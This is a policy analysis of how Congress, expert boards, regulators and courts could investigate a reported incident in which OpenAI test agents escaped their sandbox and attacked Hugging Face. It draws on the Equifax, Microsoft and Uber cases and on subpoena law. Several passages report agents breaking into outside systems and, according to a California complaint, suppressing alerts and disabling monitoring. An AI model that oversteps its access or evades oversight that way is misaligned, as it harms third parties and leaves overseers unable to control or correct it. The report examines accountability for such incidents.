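The best test of this approach in the technology sector is Congress's response to the 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, which sell lenders reports on people's debts and payments. In March 2017 the government warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees to tell them to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. Intruders got in through that website in May and stayed for 76 days. On 7 September, Equifax announced that the intruders had taken the personal data of 143 million people, a figure it later raised to 148 million.

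Two congressional inquiries ended in long reports. In one, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation a week after Equifax announced its data breach and carried it out jointly with the House Science Committee. According to the Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), staff worked for 14 months, reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents, and held transcribed interviews with three former employees who had worked directly on the company's IT. They also met with other current and former employees and with Mandiant, the forensic firm hired to investigate the breach.

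In the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the Republican staff concluded that Equifax could have prevented the breach. They blamed a management structure in which one part of the company wrote security policy and another was supposed to carry it out, with nobody clearly in charge of both. They also blamed rapid growth, which had left Equifax with old, custom-built systems that were hard to secure. And they found that Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor its most important websites. One of these certificates had allowed a monitoring device to read encrypted traffic, and for 19 months after it lapsed, nobody could see what data was leaving the network. When Equifax's staff renewed it, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost at once.

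The second report came from Levin's old subcommittee, by then led by Rob Portman, a Republican, with Tom Carper as the ranking Democrat. Majority and minority staff wrote it together and released it before the subcommittee's hearing on 7 March 2019, where Equifax's new chief executive was due to testify. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Report Highlights Equifax ‘Neglect’ Before Data Breach* (2019) summarised the report's main charge as a years-long failure to prioritise security. The staff interviewed current and former Equifax employees and, unlike the House committee, also examined how Equifax's two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, responded to the same warning.

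### What the committees added to Equifax's account

Equifax disclosed the unpatched flaw within about a week of first announcing the breach. On 3 October 2017 its former chief executive, Richard Smith, told a House subcommittee that one employee had failed to pass on the instruction to install the fix. By then the cause would have seemed fairly clear to anyone following the case.

The House committee found that this explanation was misleading. Equifax had dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior IT executive, the day before Smith testified, for failing to forward the security team's email. Payne was one of several hundred recipients, and the committee found that nobody had told him to forward it. Members did not challenge Smith's version at the hearing because they had no documents to challenge it with. This is perhaps the best evidence for the Levin Center's order of work, since the public did not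 learn what was wrong with the company's explanation until fourteen months after hearing it.

The Senate subcommittee explained in more detail how the warning got lost. The developer who knew that Equifax was using Apache Struts was not on the email list, and his manager, who was, did not pass the message along. An internal audit in 2015 had already found a backlog of more than 8,500 known flaws that Equifax had not fixed in time, and the company did not do a follow-up audit before the breach. Experian and TransUnion received the same government warning and avoided a breach.

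A company investigating itself cannot make this kind of comparison. OpenAI's engineers can explain in detail how their sandbox failed, but they cannot say whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would have caught the same agents in May. A committee can ask all four companies the same questions.

The subcommittee also learned that part of the record was missing. Equifax employees had discussed the discovery of the breach and the response to it on Microsoft Lync, an internal chat system that did not save messages by default. The company found the breach on 29 July 2017 and told staff to preserve relevant records on 22 August, but it did not start archiving the chats until 15 September. The subcommittee therefore could not recover nearly seven weeks of conversations from the period when Equifax was deciding what to do and whom to tell.

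Archiving began the day after the House committee opened its inquiry, which may be a coincidence. Even if the committee's interest prompted it, most of the loss occurred before the public knew about the breach, so no letter from Congress could have prevented it. Committees can address the loss only in advance, through a law requiring companies to keep such records, or afterwards, by reporting the loss as a finding.

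The Equifax reports were still not model investigations. *The Equifax breach report* (2018), an engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, criticised the House staff for listing the company's faults like an indictment for criminal negligence without asking how its systems got into that state. The criticism is mostly right. Legislators can use a list of failings to assign blame, but to prevent the next breach they need to know why competent people left those failings in place. The Senate staff did better on this when they traced the email.

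The House committee also gave Equifax very little time to check its draft. Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) reported the company's claim that it had still found "significant inaccuracies". The committee said that Equifax had not warned investors about cybersecurity risks in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, but a spokesman told CyberScoop that it had. Both sides could have settled this before publication by looking at the filings. The official accounts also disagree about when the security certificate expired. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had written earlier in 2018 that it lapsed about ten months before the intruders arrived. That is roughly six months later than the House committee's date, even allowing for different end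 points.

A more basic problem with using Equifax as a precedent for compulsion is that the House committee's three formal interviews were voluntary, and its summary of the inquiry mentions no subpoena. Equifax may have handed over 122,000 pages because it knew the committee's majority could demand them. That would suggest that committees need the power to compel evidence, but not that they need to use it often. Equifax also had unusually good reasons to cooperate, since the executives in charge at the time of the breach had left, whereas OpenAI's chief executive still has his job. All three interviewees were former Equifax employees, and at least one had a grievance.

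### From findings to law

The holders of this view claim that Congress can turn what it learns into law. On Equifax the record is poor.

| Recommendation | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A national security standard for companies that hold personal data | Senate subcommittee | Congress has not passed one |
| A national duty to tell victims and authorities about a breach | Senate subcommittee and House Democrats | No general law; a narrower 2022 law covers operators of critical infrastructure |
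| Better disclosure of cybersecurity risks to investors | House majority | The SEC adopted disclosure rules for listed companies in 2023 |
| A review of the Federal Trade Commission's powers | House majority | Congress has not given it a general power to fine companies for a first lapse in data security |
| Less use of Social Security numbers to identify people | House majority | No general limit on companies |
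| Retention policies that preserve records after an attack | Senate subcommittee | Left to companies |

The clearest benefit to consumers was the right to freeze their credit files for free, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their name. Congress created this right in May 2018, more than six months before the House report, so neither report prompted it. SolarWinds and a 2021 attack on a fuel pipeline did more to bring about the 2022 law on reporting attacks. A regulator issued the disclosure rules, but not until 2023.

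Part of the explanation is that the House inquiry was joint only until it came to recommendations. Republican and Democratic staff published separate reports on 10 December 2018. In *What the Next Congress Should Do* (2018), the House Oversight and Science Committee Democrats complained that the investigation had disregarded their proposals, including higher standards for notifying victims and stronger civil penalties. The senior Democrats on the two committees called the Republican report a "missed opportunity", according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach* (2018). The two parties agreed about most of what had happened at Equifax, but that was not enough to produce a bill.

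However, the Senate staff did agree on their recommendations, and Congress did not enact those either. An investigation can give legislators a reason to act and a more accurate idea of what to require, but it cannot ensure that Congress passes a law, even though some people promise that a rigorous inquiry into OpenAI will lead to one on AI.

### The objection that it takes too long

Both Equifax reports came out more than a year after the breach. Gizmodo complained at the time that House Republicans had taken 14 months to reach conclusions everyone else had reached immediately, and had then passed no law to deter another company from doing the same.

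The complaint about laws is largely justified, but the one about conclusions is less so. In September 2017 it was obvious that Equifax should have installed a patch. It was not obvious that the company had dismissed the wrong man for it, that an audit had warned about the backlog two years earlier, or that employees' chats had disappeared. Those findings took time because investigators had to read the documents and then question people about them. The account available within a month was that a single careless employee had caused the breach.

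Delay does more harm with AI, though. Website operators who failed to install patches in 2017 were still failing to install them in 2019, so the lessons of the Equifax reports were still current. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If a House committee opens an inquiry in January 2027 and takes as long as the Equifax investigators did, it will report in March 2028, about 20 months after the attack. By then, its findings about how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved may be mainly of historical interest. Its findings about management would stay useful longer, because it will still matter who had the authority to stop a test, what they knew when the alarm sounded, and what they would have lost by stopping, whatever model OpenAI is testing in 2028.

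A new inquiry could also build on existing work. OpenAI and METR have already published much of the technical account, and the letters of August and September identify most of what is missing. A committee could ask for the internal messages about the May and June warnings in its first week, interview the people who wrote them in the spring, and publish a short report on that question alone before the summer. That report would be much narrower than either of those on Equifax, but I see no reason a committee must finish studying an entire company before explaining one decision.

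An even shorter option is for Hawley to publish, before this Congress ends on 3 January, an account of what OpenAI has and has not given him. Even a brief one would spare his successor some work. House Republicans did something similar when they published their Equifax report about three weeks before they lost the majority, which put their evidence on the record before a new chair could set it aside.

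### What the incoming chairs have said

Several Democrats who expect to chair committees in 2027 have shown an interest in AI security, but mostly in general terms. The firmest sign so far that one of them intends to act comes from Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the expected chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Within a day of the election, she advertised for investigators, oversight counsel and a policy adviser on AI security and safety, the National Law Review reported. Her committee also includes the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, where Blumenthal is the senior Democrat in the outgoing Congress. If he becomes the subcommittee's chair, he could subpoena answers to the seven questions he sent Altman in September.

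In the House, Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking to chair the Science Committee and has said that she will focus on "responsible regulations for AI". That sounds more like writing rules than investigating breaches, although the Equifax case suggests that one committee can do both. Jamie Raskin's staff at House Judiciary also began advertising for investigators straight after the election, but his recent letters to technology companies were about data centres, according to another article in the National Law Review. Jim Himes, the expected chair of House Intelligence, wrote to a defence industry association in September to remind its members that they are obliged to answer Congress. The letter was not addressed to AI developers, but they could reasonably assume that he would expect the same of them.

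On election night, Robert Garcia told President Trump and the Republicans to "lawyer up". Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has told senior Democrats on House Oversight and Judiciary to prepare corruption investigations. He will also inherit Casar's August request to Mike Johnson for open hearings. The National Law Review predicts that committees will seek documents and executives' testimony on AI safety incidents and model testing, but it does not mention the Hugging Face attack by name. In late November, the newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned technology investigations were all about Nvidia.

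## The case for leaving the fact-finding to specialist boards, regulators and courts

Committee staffs are small, and the new chairs will have plenty besides AI to investigate in January. Some people therefore propose leaving the fact-finding about AI breaches to a standing board of experts, which would work out the causes of an incident and publish a report for Congress to act on. Others would leave it to regulators, state attorneys general and courts, because they can fine a company or order it to change.

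An expert board or a regulator would spare Congress the technical work, but the two would affect the company's engineers differently. A board needs engineers to talk freely about their mistakes, which they are more likely to do if nobody will punish them for it. A regulator needs evidence that will hold up when the company's lawyers challenge it, and engineers who expect a lawsuit will want their own lawyers.

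### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Most proposals for an expert board start from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They determine the probable cause of an accident and recommend ways to prevent similar ones, but they cannot fine anyone or write safety rules.

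When a plane crashes, the NTSB's lead investigator invites the organisations involved, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the investigation as "parties". Each party sends technical specialists, who help the NTSB's staff collect and check the facts. The rules exclude lawyers and insurers, and a party may not release information from the investigation without permission. Parties can submit their own views of the cause, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and the board members vote on it.

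The NTSB lets a manufacturer help investigate crashes of its own aircraft, as a party to the investigation, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The parties also watch one another, since an airline has good reason to point out a faulty part and the manufacturer has good reason to point out poor maintenance. In the Hugging Face case, the parties could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal Labs. Under the NTSB's rules, the investigators would have chosen which dates to examine and what to publish. OpenAI had a say in both decisions when METR and Redwood reviewed the incident.

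The NTSB enforces these rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing information about the crash without permission, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas.

Congress sometimes helps specialist investigators get information. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 factory workers on its door team. Boeing supplied names shortly after the hearing. The NTSB published a preliminary report about a month after the accident and voted on the cause in June 2025.

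Federal law bars anyone suing for damages over an accident from using the NTSB's report as evidence. Claimants can still use the investigators' factual reports, and the investigators can testify about what they observed, though not about the cause. The ban partly answers the worry that companies will say less if their words might end up in a lawsuit. A similar ban would not have protected OpenAI from every kind of case, because it would cover only suits for damages. A state seeking penalties or a court order could probably still quote the report.

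### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

From 2022 to January 2025, the government had a computer security board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that borrowed parts of this model. President Biden ordered its creation after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and directed it to investigate that campaign first. It began instead with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, and never investigated SolarWinds. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, argued that safer digital systems would require impartial and comprehensive accounts of major incidents.

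The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known inquiry was into Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

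The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token that the email service accepts as proof of identity, and the signing key marks the token as genuine. With the key, the hackers could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only, but a flaw in its software made the key work for organisations' accounts too.

The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced the board's review on 11 August 2023. Eight federal officials and four members from outside government took part. CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency that supported the board, said members had to step aside from reviews involving their employers' products or competitors, or their own financial interests. Robert Silvers, the chair, told the national security site Lawfare that the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, had recused herself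 because she worked for Google, a direct competitor of Microsoft.

Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair in her place. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which also competes with Microsoft and was one of the organisations that briefed the board, but by then he was running a think tank. The government members had conflicts too. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA each had an official on the board and also gave it evidence, so the board could hardly judge their part in the response as an outsider.

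The board had no power to subpoena anyone. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to pass a law granting that power, but Congress did not. The board gathered evidence from 20 organisations that volunteered it, including victims, law enforcement agencies and other large cloud companies. Microsoft gave extensive briefings and written answers, and the board's leaders thanked it for its "full cooperation".

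The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the Microsoft intrusion, dated 20 March 2024, took about seven months, half as long as the House Oversight Committee spent on Equifax. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alert for old keys still in use, and it lacked safeguards that other cloud companies had. The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert.

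The inquiry also made Microsoft correct its public account. In September 2023 the company had written that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file Windows saves when a system fails. In November it admitted to the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. By then Microsoft had considered 46 theories about the theft and still did not know how it had happened.

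Few committee staffs could have conducted that interview. The board's members understood the forensic evidence, and several had spent their careers investigating intrusions. But Microsoft took four months after its admission to issue a correction, and the board could only keep asking. The board also could not check whether Microsoft had shown it everything. Outsiders cannot easily check the board's work, because many of the report's footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized".

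### The hearing on the board's report

On 13 June 2024 the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the findings. The committee's ranking member, Bennie Thompson, said it was not a "gotcha" hearing. Thompson (2024), in *Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, listed the hearing's aims as accountability and the security of federal networks and the wider internet.

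In his written testimony, Smith accepted responsibility for "each and every one" of the issues in the report, GeekWire reported. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as less contrite in person, saying he also deflected criticism and called for consequences for foreign governments' hackers. But the company had accepted the main facts before the hearing, so members could ask what it was doing about them, while senators at the "Rogue AI" hearing had no accepted facts to start from.

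Microsoft did make changes. Smith told the committee that the company's security work was partly a response to the report (*Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, 2024). Rob Joyce, a member of the board, wrote that he had already seen "significant effort by Microsoft" to improve its basic security (*Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Neither man was neutral, but SecurityWeek also credited the report with major changes at the company.

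On the day of the hearing, ProPublica published its account of the warnings Microsoft had ignored before the SolarWinds breach. Biden had ordered an inquiry into the breach three years earlier, and it might have uncovered those warnings much sooner. But without a subpoena, the board would have depended on Microsoft to disclose them.

### The end of the board and the bills to replace it

President Trump dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's 15 members on his first full day back in office in January 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. They were investigating Chinese intrusions at American telephone companies. The Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory boards at the same time, including one on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The Record's *Trump administration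 dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* noted that the dismissed members could reapply, but it is unclear whether the department ever refilled the seats.

Trump could do this easily because Biden had created the board by executive order and Congress had never written it into law. A law would have kept the board in existence, but it might not have protected its members' jobs. In May 2025 Trump also dismissed the vice-chair of the NTSB, which Congress set up by statute decades ago.

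The idea of a similar board for AI predates the Hugging Face incident. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an "AI NTSB"?* (2023) called it surprising that the review-board model had attracted so little attention in the debate over AI rules. In 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills to create such a board. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, sponsored the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act.

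| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order | Statute | Statute |
| Place in government | Independent agency | Advisory board to Homeland Security | Independent body | Board within CISA |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Federal officials and private experts | Five, confirmed by the Senate | Chosen under rules in the bill |
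| Subpoenas | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned in press accounts; the bill has rules on access to information |
| Role of its reports | Probable cause and recommendations | Findings and recommendations | Public findings and recommendations | Causes and recommendations, without assigning liability |

Markey's board would resemble the NTSB more closely. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. This could help with the problem Andy Kim raised at the "Rogue AI" hearing, that policymakers do not know how many incidents occur. Aviation already has a similar system, which lets pilots report dangerous mistakes confidentially.

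It is less clear which AI breaches the board could investigate. ExecutiveGov says the board would cover federal civilian systems and other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, which might leave out the attack on Hugging Face that inspired the bill.

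The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties, which may give it a better chance. Its board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. But the bill would put the board in an agency of the department that dismissed the last one, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Without subpoena power, the new board would also have to rely on companies' goodwill, as the earlier board did with Microsoft.

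Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so someone will have to reintroduce them. Even if the new Congress passed one quickly, the president would have to sign it, and the board would need members, staff and offices before it could interview anyone. The board will probably come too late to lead the investigation of this breach, though it could be very useful for the next one.

Some proposals are international. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reported that more than 400 scientists signed an open letter in October calling for a body that would record AI containment failures and eventually publish them. Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system. On 3 December its AI minister would not say whether anyone had agreed to set it up, according to Global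 News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Neither body would likely have the power to make an American company hand over its logs.

Federal cybersecurity agencies could do some of the technical work sooner if OpenAI gave them the access that Senator Van Hollen requested in September. The best argument for this is that they could examine models OpenAI is using now, while an inquiry into July's attack would focus on past events. The Microsoft case shows why the agencies would need broad access. CISA could recreate only part of that intrusion because it did not have the stolen key. An agency that received OpenAI's logs but could not run its internal model would have much the same problem.

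### The case for regulators and courts

An expert board can explain why a company failed, but it cannot make the company pay for the failure or stop doing what caused it. People who prefer regulators and courts think that companies will take more care if carelessness costs them money. They also trust the way courts test evidence. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, and a judge or jury decides which account to believe.

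The case of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, shows how well regulators and courts can establish facts. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier breach there. Sullivan had the company pay the hackers $100,000 and sign agreements with them that falsely stated the hackers had taken no data. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation. Although this took almost six years, the trial established who at Uber had known about the theft and what they did to hide it. OpenAI has not given a similar account of what its own managers knew and did.

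The FTC is now investigating AI developers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Axios reported the demands the next day, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and each demand is more than 50 pages long (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). A source told Axios that the FTC would later send demands to outside firms.

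The FTC also plans to question senior executives of both companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC can compel testimony only for its own investigations, although CBS News wrote that it could make the executives testify before Congress. Altman may therefore have to answer the FTC's questions under oath even though he turned down Hawley's invitation, and the public may not hear what he says.

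### The states and the California lawsuit

State attorneys general have acted earlier and more openly than the FTC. Steve Marshall of Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, and William Tong of Connecticut said his state would join a multistate investigation (WSHU, *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents*, 2026). In Florida, James Uthmeier asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders oversee it. These officials come from both parties, so OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss their inquiries as partisan.

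State attorneys general have not always got the facts right. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI was only testing that model internally, which matters a great deal in deciding which laws apply. Experts in consumer protection law will need technical help as much as committee staff do.

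California has gone furthest. The day after the White House accord, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena extending his investigation of the Hugging Face attack to other incidents at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* pointed out that the subpoena did not mean he had found a violation. Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena.

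California's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents into other people's systems. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. California wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

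The state also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

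According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about intrusions, most of which had not been made public before.

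California's subpoena of OpenAI is the best evidence so far for leaving the matter to law enforcement. House Democrats asked OpenAI in August how often its models had broken their limits, and OpenAI gave them no count. By mid-November California had one, and a state investigator put it in a public court document while members of Congress were still waiting for answers to their letters. The subpoena may not fully explain the difference, because OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity and perhaps did not have a total in August.

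The complaint also cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including its admission in October that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's cases support that to some extent, but other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI if it had misled the public about its own. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

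### Closed files and settlements

Most law enforcement investigations produce much less public information than this. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC confirmed its investigation but declined to give details. That is normal, and often fair to companies that may have done nothing wrong. But if the FTC drops the case, the public may never learn what it found.

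In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle cases brought by the FTC, another federal agency and the states. Congress had no power to impose such a payment. But the company neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, and because it settled, no trial tested them. To learn why the warning about the flaw never reached the right developer, one still has to read the Senate subcommittee's report.

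A lawsuit can also end before the facts are settled. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025, almost five years after the intrusion became public. The suit made some of the company's internal messages public, but it never produced a verdict on whether investors had been deceived.

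The legal claim also affects what investigators look for. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it asks about marketing and privacy policies. Those records may show whether OpenAI misled its customers, but they may not show why staff let a test continue after the alarm on 27 June. The FTC may not be independent of the White House either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the administration's AI task force, which Engadget thought more interested in promoting American industry than regulating it. But he has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone, so he may not be lenient with them.

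### Using this work without waiting for it

A committee can leave some of the work to other investigators without waiting for them to finish. Pending lawsuits do not stop Congress from investigating the same events. In January, a chair could ask OpenAI for a copy of everything it has given California, including the list behind the figure of 80. OpenAI has already collected that material, so it could not plausibly claim to need several more months to find it.

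The chair could also ask the FTC for the documents it has received. Federal law restricts what the FTC can disclose about them, but makes an exception for congressional committees, provided the FTC tells the company about the request. The committee would have to be careful with trade secrets and anything that could damage the FTC's case. It should also talk to prosecutors before offering a witness immunity, because immunity can make a later prosecution much harder.

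California's lawsuit also helps, because a company being sued has a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence. Equifax lost its employees' chats before anyone outside the company knew to ask for them. OpenAI would not have that excuse if it lost messages about May and June now. A committee could ask it in writing which records it has preserved and when it told staff to keep them.

Committees can then concentrate on questions that nobody else is likely to answer. They could ask Ferguson in public whether the FTC thinks consumer-protection law covers an internal test that harmed another business but never reached a customer. If he says no, Congress will have found a gap in the law without reading any logs. If he says yes, members can ask the FTC why it set no standard for such tests before July, or ask the Government Accountability Office to find out.

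## Subpoenas: what Congress can compel, and how it is enforced

OpenAI can decline a committee's request for the files it gave California. If the committee subpoenas them, OpenAI must hand them over unless it has a valid legal objection, and it cannot ask a court to cancel the subpoena in advance. Most companies comply once they receive or expect a subpoena. A company determined to refuse can probably delay for eight months to a year, because Congress has to go through a court or the Justice Department to force it to comply.

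The Senate Commerce Committee's 2017 inquiry into breaches at Yahoo shows how much can depend on a committee's willingness to issue a subpoena. The committee wanted Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's former chief executive, to explain data thefts that had affected all three billion of the company's accounts. She declined several invitations, and the committee subpoenaed her on 25 October. She testified on 8 November, although her representative maintained that she was appearing voluntarily. The subpoena got the committee her testimony, but not an explanation of how the intruders behind the largest theft had got in, which she said Yahoo still did not know.

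Amazon turned down the Senate Intelligence Committee's invitation to the SolarWinds hearing in February 2021, saying it had briefed officials privately. Senators of both parties complained, and Susan Collins suggested that the committee consider other steps if the company kept refusing. The committee had the same subpoena power as the Commerce Committee, but it held the hearing without Amazon and did not publicly issue a subpoena.

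### The test of a valid subpoena

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress's power to make laws includes the power to gather the information it needs to make them, by force if necessary. The Senate was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal, and it had subpoenaed his brother, a private citizen. A lower court thought the Senate was putting Daugherty on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress could pass laws on how the Justice Department did its work, and the brother's evidence might help Congress write them.

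The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists the conditions that courts now apply to committee subpoenas. The chamber must have given the committee authority over the subject. The inquiry must have a legislative purpose, and the questions must be pertinent to it.

Congress can easily show a legislative purpose. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted that an investigation may run up "blind alleys" and need not have a predictable result. Courts also do not examine members' motives. An inquiry into AI breaches would comfortably meet this requirement, since Congress could regulate how developers test their models and already has bills on the subject.

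Committees have had more trouble showing that their questions are pertinent. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), a union organiser answered questions about himself but refused to name former Communists. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating, so he could not tell which questions he had to answer. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a former college teacher who had refused similar questions, because the subject of the investigation was clear. A chair investigating OpenAI can avoid this problem by stating the subject in the subpoena and again at the start of each hearing, and by explaining how a disputed question relates to it.

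Congress can investigate a private firm's conduct if it could legislate on that conduct. Companies sometimes argue that their business is private. The Supreme Court took that view in 1880 in *Kilbourn v. Thompson*, which arose from a House inquiry into a property investment pool, but it has since called the decision's loose language "severely discredited".

A pending lawsuit does not excuse a witness from complying with a subpoena. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) recounts the case of an oil executive who told senators in the 1920s that he would save his evidence for the courts. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for contempt. OpenAI could not refuse a subpoena on the ground that California is suing it, as long as the committee wants the evidence for its own work and not simply to help the state.

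Committees are more likely to lose because they exceed their jurisdiction or ignore their own rules. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had withheld records from a committee on lobbying, because he had tried to influence the public rather than Congress directly. In 1966 it reversed another witness's conviction because the committee's rules required a majority vote to approve each major investigation and it had not held one. If any successor to Hawley continues his inquiry in a subcommittee on disaster management, OpenAI's lawyers could cite the 1953 ruling and argue that a break-in at a website for AI models is not a disaster. A subpoena from the full committee, or from its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, would be much harder to challenge.

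The Constitution's other limits are weaker than they sound. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonably broad demands, but in 1960 the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena for all of an organisation's "records, correspondence and memoranda" on a specified subject. The Court has never thrown out a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds. Separately, developers can claim privilege over some documents.

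### What *Mazars* added

In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court made it harder for committees to obtain a president's personal records. Courts must now consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how much the subpoena burdens the president.

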